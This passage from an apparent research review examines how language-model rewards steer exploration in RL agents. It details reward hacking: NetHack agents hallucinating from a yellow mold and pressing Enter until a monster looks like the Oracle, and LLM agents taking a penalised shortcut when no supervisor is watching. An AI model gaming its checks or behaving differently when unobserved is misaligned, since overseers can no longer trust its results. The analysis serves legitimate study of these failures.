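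Inspection is the better choice for learning. An agent that chose it could generate a convincing imitation of the display, because it already has the rules for the digits and colours. An agent that chose play can't reconstruct the missing answer. However long it has waited in silence, the alarm may still ring later. Viteri and colleagues measure this loss as the error in reproducing the startup answer, in the possible world where the error is largest. For an agent that inspects with probability $s$, the error is

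$D = \dfrac{1-s}{2} .$

It is zero if the agent always inspects and one half, no better than a coin toss, if it never does.

A count-based bonus nevertheless favours play, because play produces more varied labels. In Viteri and colleagues' version, the agent earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for seeing a label it has already seen $N$ times. In a simplified tally, 100 sightings of the same label earn about 19, while 25 sightings of each of four labels earn about 35. If the scoring period lasts at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection. Every policy that maximises either of Viteri and colleagues' two rewards for surprising observations also skips inspection, for any discount factor below 1. A reward for control over future observations favours play as well, because the agent can still change the digit on the display.

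The failure can also occur without a language model, and none of these proofs covers a reward from one. A language model would probably rate "inspect" above "play" from the words alone, and a bias toward plausible steps would then help. If the designer swapped the two labels, the same bias would probably lead the agent to the less informative mode.

Viteri and colleagues point out that their result concerns the best policy for each reward, and that an agent may gather other evidence during training. An agent that ends up always choosing play may have tried inspection many times first. In a sparse task, these early attempts can be enough if one of them reaches the task reward, but the result does not establish how likely that is.

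### Five choices

An invented example shows how quickly that probability can change. A task requires five choices, each between two options, and gives a reward only if all five are right. A language model rates one option in each pair as plausible. One agent chooses at random, while another has learned from the language model's rewards to take the plausible option 95% of the time.

The random agent succeeds with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, whatever the solution looks like. The other agent's chances depend on how many of the five correct options look implausible. If there are $k$ of them, it succeeds with probability $0.95^{5-k} \times 0.05^k$:

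| Correct options that look implausible | Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts until first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 467 |
| 3 | 0.00011 | about 8,900 |
| 4 | 0.0000059 | about 168,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 3.2 million |

If all five correct options look plausible, the biased agent needs one or two attempts, while the random agent needs 32. If none does, the biased agent's chance of success is about 3 in 10 million. Each additional correct option that looks implausible makes the biased agent 19 times less likely to succeed. If only one looks implausible, the biased agent still does slightly better than the random agent, because its advantage on the other four outweighs its disadvantage on that one.

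An agent can therefore still complete an otherwise ordinary task when one step goes unrewarded, provided it has a reasonable chance of taking that step by accident. In ELLM, the unrewarded step was making a wood pickaxe, which the agents were unlikely to do by chance.

In this example, raising the reward for success from 500 to 500 million would not change any of the probabilities. The size of the reward affects what the agent learns only after its first success, so a larger reward doesn't make that success come sooner. Motif's large weight on the task reward therefore protects well against a changed objective, but it doesn't help when the agent never tries the solution.

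As training continues, a real agent's probability of taking the plausible option rises above 95%. If it reaches 99%, the chance of five implausible choices in a row is one in ten billion. Klissarov and colleagues slow this narrowing with an entropy term, a standard addition to training that rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. But the term acts on one choice at a time, while the solution in the example needs five unlikely choices in the same attempt.

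### Deceptive tasks

A task is deceptive when apparent progress leads away from the solution. The classic example is a maze where the exit is just behind a wall, but the only route to it starts by leading away. A search that rewards closeness to the exit produces attempts that score higher and higher but end in the dead end beside the wall. To find the real route, it would have to accept lower-scoring attempts for a long time.

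In work published in 2011, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes of this kind, repeatedly keeping the most promising networks and varying them slightly. One version kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, kept those whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished, regardless of their distance from the exit. On the harder maze, the search for closeness usually got stuck, while novelty search usually found the way out.

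Potential-based shaping wouldn't remove this difficulty. If the potential is higher near the exit, the theory guarantees that the long way round is still the best policy. But for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimated values, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to initializing the table with the potentials. The learner therefore starts with too high an estimate for the dead end. It can correct the estimate through experience, but that may take a long time in a large maze.

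A language model's reward becomes deceptive in the same way when the sensible steps lead to a dead end. The players in section 1 who went straight to the princess had this problem, because the larger rewards were in the empty space that nobody had a reason to search. A novelty bonus would have suited that game better.

Novelty search would not necessarily do better in NetHack. A robot's final position in a maze is a point on a map, so a search for new positions will soon cover most of them. A NetHack game can differ from earlier games in far more ways, most of them unrelated to finding the stairs.

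### A language model as the player

In a recent set of experiments, capable agents settled on a strategy too early. The language model has a different role here, choosing the actions itself. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to play small grid games presented as text. Some of the games have a visible reward, which the models are trained to increase, and a hidden reward, which also measures whether the agent behaves as the designer intended.

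In one of these games, a shortcut to the goal crosses a penalised tile, but the visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models quickly learned to take the shortcut. Two of the three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the third stalled. The largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, though its training stopped before the results fully settled.

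According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never found the safe path because they could read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the beginning. The training method compares four attempts at a time and reinforces the better ones. If all four take the shortcut, the comparison provides no information about any other route.

They tried several remedies:

- Giving credit to individual steps, as well as whole attempts, led to the same result.
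- A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small entropy bonus had no effect on the strategies, and one ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text.

The evidence for an exploration failure is weaker than this list suggests, because better behaviour would often have earned the models little or no extra visible reward. Without the supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe path, so an agent that had tried both would still choose the shortcut. In another game, a boat should complete laps but can also collect reward by moving back and forth over one tile. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models moved back and forth and earned a visible reward of about 22. A larger model that completed laps without this training earned a visible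 reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48, so switching to laps would have raised the smaller models' visible reward by only about two points.

A third game is better evidence, because its visible and hidden rewards are the same. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. The smaller models treated water as the goal, probably because reaching either one ends the game. Ending early also scored better than wandering around, so training reinforced the mistake. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but other runs did not. Most of the models failed to learn the better strategy even though it would have earned much more.

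These results apply only loosely to ELLM and Motif. In both methods, the language model influences the reward, while a separate network chooses the actions. That network starts out acting more or less at random and becomes biased gradually, so it may stumble on an odd solution early in training. A language model that plays the game itself is biased from the first move. The same competence can also help. The larger model that completed laps had received no description of the task, and it did better than a related model that Çağatan and Zhao had told to complete them.

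### Why the bias often pays

The five-choice example favors the random agent because each choice has only two options. Suppose each of the five choices has ten options instead, one plausible and nine implausible. The random agent succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. The biased agent still takes the plausible option 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two of the five correct options are implausible, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, more than twice as often as the random agent. With only two options per choice, two implausible steps made the biased agent about 15 times less likely to succeed than the random one.

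More generally, when each choice has two options, the bias helps as long as fewer than about 22% of the correct steps look implausible. With ten options, the limit rises to about 44%, because an agent with more useless options gains more by ignoring most of them, even if it sometimes ignores a useful one.

The best argument for accepting plausibility bias is that agents that explore without it are limited too. They have a finite number of attempts, and in a large game they use nearly all of them on behaviour that no task would reward. The experiments so far mostly support this argument. ELLM outperformed the Novelty reward in a version of Crafter with 260 actions, many of them senseless. In NetHack, Motif reached the third and fourth levels, which RND never did.

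The argument depends on how the implausible steps are distributed. If one step in a hundred is odd, the task is easy for the biased agent when those steps can happen at any time, but much harder when it must take five of them in a row before anything useful happens. Averaging over a whole game would hide this difference. For example, a plan that requires the agent to throw away its weapon, walk into a dead end and wait there may contain only a few strange actions among thousands of ordinary ones.

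Researchers could estimate the limit for a real task by having the annotator score every message in recordings of successful games. The share of messages that score below Motif's threshold would measure how often a successful player goes without the reward, and an agent would be most likely to turn back during the longest run of these messages. Steps that produce no message would need captions first to be counted.

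## The hallucination strategy in the NetHack oracle task

In NetHack's oracle task, agents trained with Motif's reward succeeded with a strategy that few people would consider sensible. The Oracle lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. In the version that Klissarov and colleagues used, the agent earns its reward of 50 only by standing next to the Oracle.

| Reward in training | Success on the original task |
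|---|---|
| Task reward alone | None |
| Task reward plus a novelty bonus (RND, NovelD or E3B) | No meaningful progress |
| Motif's intrinsic reward alone | None |
| Motif's intrinsic reward plus the task reward | About 30% |

Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier agent that had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But when they watched their successful agents play, they found that the hero almost never went past the first level.

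### A success check that reads the screen

NetHack gives every kind of monster its own number, called a glyph, and the learning environment passes the agent a grid of these numbers covering the map. On a text screen the Oracle appears as @, a symbol shared by about 80 kinds of monster, including shopkeepers, but its glyph is unique. The agent succeeds when the Oracle's glyph appears in a square next to the hero, so standing next to a shopkeeper doesn't count.

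The agent can exploit this reward because the grid records how things look to the hero. While the hero is hallucinating, NetHack draws each monster as another monster chosen at random, and the grid records the false glyph. If that glyph is the Oracle's, the agent gets its reward, whatever creature is really there. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Reward hacking that corrupts the signal used to compute the reward is often called wireheading.

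### What the agents did

The successful agents followed the same routine:

1. The hero stays on the first level and survives for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold.
3. It eats the corpse at once and begins to hallucinate.
4. It finds another monster and stays next to it without attacking, although the monster may attack.
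5. The monster's appearance keeps changing. In the example that Klissarov and colleagues published, it looks like a yeti at one point. Eventually it looks like the Oracle, and the episode ends in success.

The first step is already hard. Every game has a new dungeon, so the agent can't know in advance where to find a mold. It also has to avoid starving, and the occasional corpse of a weak monster won't feed it indefinitely.

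Such a long wait may seem to conflict with discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, as section 6 showed, a success more than about 830 steps away is worth less than the reward for one message now. But a mold can appear at any moment. Suppose the chance is $h = 1/3000$ per step (an invented figure), and that each step spent next to a monster while hallucinating has a chance $p = 1/385$ of showing the Oracle. Ignoring the risk of death, the value of waiting is

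$500 \cdot \dfrac{h}{1-\gamma(1-h)} \cdot \dfrac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \approx 3.3 .$

This equals about 28 of the example messages from section 4, so an agent that has learned the routine has a reason to wait, even though the wait averages 3,000 steps.

### Could this work three times in ten?

In an online discussion of the result, a NetHack player doubted that the strategy could succeed so often. The game has about 385 kinds of monster. If a hallucinating hero sees a new one each turn, and all are equally likely, the chance of having seen the Oracle after $n$ turns is

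$P(n) = 1 - \left(\dfrac{384}{385}\right)^n ,$

which reaches 30% only after about 137 turns. A beginning hero is unlikely to survive that long next to a hostile monster. The hero's own pet would be safer company, but it moves faster than the hero and tends to wander off.

The player understated the objection. The hallucination lasts about 200 turns, and a hero who spent all of them next to a monster would have about a 41% chance of seeing the Oracle. To succeed in 30% of all games, the agent would have to spend the whole hallucination next to a monster in almost three quarters of them.

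One of Motif's lead researchers then looked at the agent's behaviour again and found that the agent also presses Enter, a step the paper had left out. The environment provides this key for moving on to the next message, and pressing it takes no time in the game. The monster therefore gets no turn to attack, but the hallucinated appearances still change. The agent can stand next to the monster and press Enter until it looks like the Oracle.

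If all monsters are equally likely, this takes 385 presses on average, and 886 presses give a 90% chance of success. The environment's original design includes a penalty of 0.001 for any action that doesn't advance the game's clock. At that rate, the presses incur an average total penalty of about 0.4, compared with a reward of 50.

With the extra step, a 30% success rate is believable. Once the hero is hallucinating next to a monster, success is very likely, so the rate probably depends mainly on how often the hero finds a yellow mold before dying. The last stage is also safer than Klissarov and colleagues suggest when they write that the agent has to "hope to survive the encounter". However, the explanation relies on a brief reply that gives no figures for how often the agents used the key.

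### What the language model contributed

The agent found the hallucination strategy by trial and error, without any suggestion from the language model. The model, acting as annotator, had only compared pairs of messages before the agent's training began, and its prompt didn't mention the Oracle.

Its preferences did matter, though, because agents without them never learned to succeed. Motif's reward trains the agent to survive and fight, and it may also have encouraged the hero to eat the mold. The messages that the reward model scored highest include two offers to eat a corpse, one of a sewer rat and one of a partly eaten rothe (an animal found in the dungeon). Motif gives the reward as soon as the offer appears, before the hero has eaten anything, and an offer that names a new kind of corpse counts as a new message. An agent trained on this reward therefore has a reason to try eating whatever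 it kills.

This may have helped the agent discover hallucination, but that is an inference. Klissarov and colleagues didn't report an experiment that removed the reward for these messages, and a hero who lives for thousands of turns has to eat anyway. Nothing in the ranking suggests that the annotator favoured hallucination itself. The message "Everything looks SO boring now.", which NetHack prints when a hallucination ends, was among the least preferred. Motif's threshold sets such low scores to zero, though, so the agent lost no reward when the message appeared.

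The first success could have been an accident. Suppose a hallucinating hero sees 20 screens with a monster next to it before one of them dies or moves away. The chance that at least one screen shows the Oracle is roughly 5%. One success in every 20 such encounters could be enough to start the learning, because the published training command runs for two billion steps and a single success adds 500 to the agent's total. Agents trained only on Motif's reward should also sometimes succeed by accident, but if yellow molds are rare, this may happen too seldom to show up in the success rate.

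The final stage must come from the task reward. Motif rewards kills, so a hero who leaves a monster alone gives up a small intrinsic reward, but this loss hardly matters compared with the reward of 500 for success.

### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call the general pattern misalignment by composition, in which two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour when an agent trains on one of them, but training on their sum leads to behaviour that nobody intended. In this case, the agent learned to survive and fight from the intrinsic reward, which let it exploit a flawed check in the task reward. An agent trained only on the intrinsic reward had the skills but no reason to wait beside a monster, while one trained only on the task reward never became capable enough to earn anything.

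The phrase "acceptable behaviour" obscures a difference between the two rewards. Agents trained on the task reward alone were harmless because they learned nothing, which is little evidence of how a capable agent would behave under that reward. The task reward is 50 for either a hallucinated Oracle or the real one, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer the real one. The case can therefore be read as ordinary reward hacking, in which the task reward was flawed from the start and Motif made the agent skilled enough to find the flaw.

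Training an agent on Motif's reward first, and then on the task reward alone, could help to separate these readings. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, the strategy would depend on the skills, and adding the rewards together would be only one way to supply them. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such a test.

On either reading, a designer who tested the two rewards separately would have found nothing wrong, because the problem appears only when an agent has both the ability and the incentive. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with chat models, whose developers often combine several rewards in training, but they give no example.

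### The same instructions in different words

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a second prompt that meant nearly the same as the first. In it, they called the two texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", told the annotator to summarise the texts' obvious effects, and asked it to comment on uncertainty. The sentence naming score, kills, gold and stairs stayed the same but came later in the prompt. They used the same pairs of messages, so only the annotator's answers could differ.

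With the reward learned from these answers, plus the task reward, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. On the score task, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts. Klissarov and colleagues think this is because many styles of play can earn a good score, while the oracle task has a much narrower definition of success.

Klissarov and colleagues didn't trace the change to particular messages. The offers to eat corpses may have dropped in the ranking, which would have made accidental hallucination less common. Or the agents may have come across the real Oracle first. Training reinforces whichever strategy first earns an agent the large task reward, so a small difference in early exploration could determine its final strategy. The first explanation would be fairly easy to check, because they have published the annotator's answers to both prompts.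 A researcher could train a reward model on each set and compare the scores for eating a yellow mold.

They tested only one alternative wording, so the result doesn't measure how often a prompt leads to hallucination. It still shows that reading the prompt is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour, because a designer couldn't have told from either wording that one of them would produce an agent that eats molds and presses Enter.

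### Counting only sober success

A more direct remedy is to correct the check. In a version of the task called oracle-sober, the agent succeeds only if it is next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, though less often than on the original task. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone did slightly better than agents trained without it.

This result is better evidence of exploration than the 30% success rate, because the agents could no longer succeed by hallucinating on the first level. It also means that the first agents, which used the same default prompt, could have found the intended solution. They probably learned to hallucinate instead because that strategy was easier to find by accident and avoided the stronger monsters further down.

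Klissarov and colleagues expect that a better prompt would help the agent succeed more often without hallucinating, but they didn't test this. Two branches lead down from the upper dungeon and the Oracle is in only one of them, so a prompt that mentioned the task could steer the agent into the right branch.

The correction was simple, but the researchers found the loophole only when they inspected the agents' games. Until then, the success rate looked like a breakthrough on a very hard task. Recording the deepest level reached in each successful game would also have revealed the loophole, because a hero can't meet the real Oracle on level one.

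### Larger and newer annotators

A more capable annotator doesn't necessarily prevent the exploit. Under the original check, agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 found the Oracle much more consistently than those trained with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Since the agents trained with the largest annotator succeeded mostly by hallucinating, it probably made reward hacking more frequent, though Klissarov and colleagues don't describe how the agents trained with the smaller ones played.

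Zheng and colleagues retrained Motif with Llama 3.1 (section 4), which is the closest thing to a repetition with newer annotators. They report only their agents' success rate on the original oracle task, which doesn't show whether those agents ate molds on the first level or went down to look for the Oracle.

Their agents may have had more ways to hallucinate, because the game settings let them drink potions, one of which causes hallucination in NetHack. The crude word-matching reward from section 4 also did well on the oracle task. If the agents trained with it were also hallucinating, the exploit would not depend on a language model's judgement, and any reward that kept the hero alive and active for long enough might lead to it. Recordings of successful games, or another training run on the sober version, would be enough to check this.

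### Plausible events in an implausible plan

The oracle task shows that a reward built from plausible events does not confine an agent to plausible behaviour. Motif's annotator never received a sequence of events, so it could not reject a plan whose parts looked reasonable. Killing and eating a monster are normal in NetHack, but staying next to one and pressing Enter hundreds of times is not. Motif has no penalty for this, and the task reward is far larger than what the agent gives up.

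This fits the five-choice example in section 6, where an agent that favoured plausible options could still find a solution with one implausible step, but almost never one with five. The hallucination strategy is odd as a whole, but Motif already encouraged most of its steps. Only the last part went against the intrinsic reward, and the agent could discover it by accident. A strategy made entirely of steps that the annotator ranked low would have been much harder to find, whether it was a loophole or the intended solution.

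Plausibility bias is therefore a poor safeguard against reward hacking. It makes some exploits less likely, but it can make others easier to reach by training the skills they require. An annotator given an account of the whole game might have flagged the use of the Enter key, or at least a hero who appeared to have found the Oracle without leaving the first level. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues considered feedback on full episodes impractical for long tasks because a language model could process only a limited amount of text at once.

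## Whether the suggestions resemble what people choose

ELLM and Motif both use a language model as a stand-in for human judgement. Klissarov and colleagues took their agents' milder treatment of the pet as evidence of human-like play, but neither they nor Du and colleagues asked people to choose goals in the same games. Two later studies did compare people's goals with a language model's. In one, the goals came from a fixed menu, and in the other, people and a model invented their own.

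### A menu of six potions

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a potion-brewing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. On each turn the player picks one of six potions as a goal, selects ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. Four of the potions need two ingredients and two need four. A random guess is right one time in 12 for a short recipe and one time in 24 for a long one. Some recipes share parts, so learning one can help with another.

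After 12 practice turns with assigned goals, players had 144 turns of free choice. They then took a surprise test, which included each potion four times and added two new ones that a player could work out from the others. People got no extra pay for learning recipes, so any effort to learn was largely their own choice. The human data came from 175 people in an earlier experiment. Five language models each played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments to imitate people.

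To measure how widely players spread their choices, Molinaro and colleagues used the entropy of their goals,

$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i ,$

where $p_i$ is the share of a player's free choices that went to potion $i$. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for one who picks all six equally often. $e^H$ gives a rough number of goals in regular use, which is 5.3 at people's average entropy and 1.1 at GPT-5's.

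| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Same goal as on the previous turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Choices of a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
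| Correct recipes in the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct recipes for the new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during free choice because they typically found one recipe and kept using it. Both models had a median test score of about 17%, which is what a player who knows only one of the six recipes would score. Molinaro and colleagues compare this behavior to reward hacking, although the prompt didn't include an instruction to learn all the recipes. Both models also preferred the easier, two-ingredient potions, while people chose them no more often than the 67% expected from random choice.

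In all 50 runs, Claude most often chose the first potion on the list, and in most runs it never got a recipe right during free choice. On average, 62% of its choices were two-ingredient potions, which matches the average for people, but the median was 100%. In most runs Claude chose an easy potion almost every time, and in others a hard one, probably depending on which came first.

High entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration. Centaur spread its choices widely but learned little. Its entropy fell to 0.01 at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the variety in its choices came mainly from random sampling.

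Gemini came closest to people, repeating goals and choosing easy ones about as often as they did, but its entropy was significantly lower. Nearly all its runs ended with almost perfect test scores, while people's scores varied widely. When Molinaro and colleagues combined their measures, every model's runs were on average farther from the most similar person than people were from each other.

### Reasoning, personas and different wording

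Molinaro and colleagues then asked some of the models to reason step by step, or to act as one of the original participants, who were university students. In another version they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. These are the resulting goal entropies:

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
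| Acting as a participant | 1.56 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Acrobatic moves | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

They conclude that these changes made little difference, which is true of GPT-5 but not of Gemini or Qwen3. GPT-5 also stayed at 0.03 when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients. Reasoning raised Gemini's entropy to the human level and more than tripled Qwen3's, though Qwen3 remained far below people. Gemini's entropy fell by a third with the acrobatic moves. The variety of a model's goals can therefore depend a good deal on the prompt.

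The text format doesn't seem to explain the gap, because a newer model, GPT-5.4, had an entropy of 0.30 when it played through the same kind of web page as the human participants. In a second game, players chose one kind of sea animal to collect and could switch when another became more plentiful. People tended to stick with their first choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen3 were about as persistent as people, GPT-5 was more persistent, and Claude abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs.

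A model that chooses a narrow range of goals may still be able to explore widely. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, asked four models to discover new elements by combining old ones in the game Little Alchemy 2. In 500 attempts, people found 42 on average, GPT-4o found 35, and OpenAI's o1 found 177. So at least one model explored widely when discovery was the assigned task, whereas the potion game left players to decide whether to pursue discovery. But *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that language models explored too little even when their task was to find good solutions within a fixed number of attempts.

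### Inventing ways to pass the time

Having a model choose goals from a menu can't show which ones it would leave out, because the menu lists them all. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Lu, Song and colleagues asked 176 people to imagine a room containing 25 or 32 listed objects and invent at least three tasks to pass the time. They produced 575 usable tasks. GPT-4o produced 568 from the same instructions, and another 575 when it was also given a participant's psychological profile, which covered values and thinking style.

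| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o without profiles | GPT-4o with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music, mostly involving a kalimba (a thumb piano) | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Tasks for several players, when the room contained another person | 58% | 29% | 24% |

With profiles, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic, such as writing or making music. People's tasks were more evenly mixed and included many more things to do with others, such as guessing games and pillow fights. The profiles didn't make the model's tasks more social. Human participants who valued change over tradition invented tasks that other people found more novel and more fun, but the model's tasks didn't show this pattern even with profiles.

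Lu and colleagues had 75 people rate the tasks without knowing whether a person or GPT-4o had written them. The raters found GPT-4o's tasks more mentally demanding, less physical, more novel and more fun than the participants' tasks. The comparison is uneven because it included every task the participants wrote but only the first that GPT-4o produced for each profile. If first ideas tend to be better, this favours the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on human approval discourages mundane ideas such as resting or cleaning, but they didn't test this. They also tested only one model, so the results may not hold for others.

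GPT-4o's ideas could get high novelty ratings without being varied, because raters judge a task against what they expect people to do. Playing the kalimba could seem original to them even though music was one of the model's common suggestions. An agent trained on those suggestions would keep getting the same goal, even if raters considered it original.

### Typical of people or typical of the model

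These results complicate the idea of plausibility bias, because a language model can steer an agent toward human-typical goals, which people choose often, or toward model-typical goals, which a language model produces often. In the study by Lu and colleagues, tidying a room was human-typical but not model-typical, and music was the reverse.

An agent guided by the goals a language model typically suggests could therefore miss behaviour that people would consider ordinary. Human advice can also be narrow, as when the players studied by Dubey and colleagues all headed for the princess, but it would leave out different behaviour.

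Language models also show recognisable habits when they are not given a task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model that could run code, set its own tasks over many runs. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. The model also repeated tasks when it had not recorded doing them.

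The habits differ between models. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models they could do what they wanted and ran each three times. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in every run. The details of the projects varied even when the general pattern stayed the same. Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which probably made the runs more alike, and had no human participants for comparison.

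Whether different models converge on the same ideas is less certain. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer each open-ended request 50 times. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that the study collected no human answers, so it can't show that models resemble each other more than people do. They also found that answers to the same request often score as similar even when the ideas differ.

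In their own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest formed a long tail of less common comparisons. If suggested goals follow the same pattern, a useful goal could be among a model's rare answers and never reach the agent. ELLM makes this more likely by storing the answer to each caption and reusing it. As an invented example, suppose a goal appears in 2% of answers, and ELLM stores independent answers to 50 captions where the goal would fit. The chance that none of them contains it is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, and further training on the same captions wouldn't reduce it.

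### The right average with too little variety

A model can also match people on average and still lack their variety. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting they found mathematics problems. The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings across problems. When the people were split randomly into two halves, one half's averages explained 72% of the variation in the other's, so some models predicted people's averages about as well as another group of people would.

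The individual ratings matched less well. Mishra and colleagues measured how far one group's ratings would have to move, on average, to reproduce the distribution of another's on a scale from 0 to 100. The distance was 9.5 points between the two halves of the human group and 12.4 to 21.9 points between people and the individual models. Part of that distance could come from a model rating everything too high or too low. Their second survey gives clearer evidence of lost variety. In it, 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad said how important various reasons were for finding a problem interesting. The contestants used the whole range of answers for each reason, while most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts.

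This matters for exploration because the same gap can recur in every training run. Suppose an adviser has a 20% chance of leaving out a useful goal, and a researcher trains ten agents. If each agent has a different adviser and the omissions are independent, the chance that none of the agents receives the goal is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If one model gives all ten agents the same list, the chance is 20%. The average doesn't show this difference, because eight of the ten agents receive the goal on average in both cases. Codex's failure to suggest a wood pickaxe was a gap of this kind. It affected every run, so training more agents with the same suggestions would not have filled it.

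Goal entropy in the potion game measures variety within one run, not across runs. GPT-5 rarely changed its goal during a run, but the potion it chose most often wasn't always in the same place on the menu. Fifty runs may therefore have covered several potions between them. That variety may have arisen only because Molinaro and colleagues used ten versions of the game with the potions in different orders.

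### From choosing goals to training an agent

Neither Molinaro and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues trained an agent on the goals their models chose, so the harm to exploration remains unmeasured. Some of the differences between the models' choices and people's would matter less in ELLM. Its filter would stop GPT-5's repetition, and in the closed-form version the model couldn't favor a goal for being first on a menu.

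The tasks in *Mind the Gap* are closer to ELLM's open-ended version, since the model could write anything. But the ideas that come to mind in a living room differ from those in a survival game. ELLM's prompt also lists the mostly physical verbs the agent can use, so GPT-4o's preference for mental and artistic tasks might hardly appear in Crafter.

The results apply even less directly to Motif, whose annotator never picks a goal. A model that would brew the same potion 144 times might still judge a new potion to be better progress than an empty flask. The ratings that Mishra and colleagues collected are closer to what the annotator does, but they concern mathematics problems rather than steps in a game.

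For ELLM, the most relevant human data come from people playing Crafter. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children play a slightly simplified version for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. Some players talked to themselves. One asked, "How do I make a wooden pickaxe?", and another planned to build a table and then make the pickaxe. These players named the goal that Codex left out, although more than half of the adults and about three quarters of the children had played Minecraft.

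Lidayan and colleagues didn't compare the players with a language model, but they published the recordings. A researcher could describe the same situations to a model, ask it for goals, and check which of the players' spoken goals it misses. The sample would be small because many players said nothing, and the researcher would have to infer any goals those players had from what they did.

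## Ways to keep exploration from narrowing

Du and colleagues propose four remedies for goals that the language model leaves out. One is to add a novelty bonus such as RND to ELLM's reward. The other three change the model's suggestions by telling it what the agent has already achieved, putting knowledge of the game into the prompt, or fine-tuning it (training it further) on data from the task. They tried only the prompt remedy, and only in part, by mentioning Minecraft (section 2). They used RND only as a baseline to compare with ELLM. Other researchers have since tested a version of each remedy, mostly with methods other than ELLM.

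### Adding a novelty bonus

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, adapted Motif to images and combined it with a novelty bonus. GPT-4 served as the annotator and picked the more interesting of two screenshots, so the reward model scored images by interest. The novelty bonus comes from several networks that all try to predict what will happen next. They disagree most where the agent has little experience, so the agent earns a reward for disagreement:

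$r_t = r_t^{\text{sem}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{dis}} .$

Here $r_t^{\text{sem}}$ is the interest score and $r_t^{\text{dis}}$ is the disagreement. The weight $\beta$ is small until the interest score passes a threshold, and larger after that. The agent therefore heads for something interesting, such as a key, and tries new actions when it gets there.

The tests used two tasks from MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack, and the agents received no task reward while exploring. In both tasks the agent has to fetch a key, which opens a door in one and a chest in the other. Over ten seeds, SENSEI agents completed both tasks more often than agents with only the disagreement bonus. Agents with only the interest score often picked up the key in the door task but didn't search well enough to find and open the door. In the chest task they carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside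 it.

Opening the chest ends the episode, while standing next to it with the key earns a high score at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score of 1 per step forever is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and an agent that opens the chest gives up almost all of that. The novelty bonus gave the agent a reason to try opening the chest. But the comparison probably makes a language model's reward look weaker than it would be in Motif, because the agents with only the interest score also had no episodic count to shrink repeated rewards.

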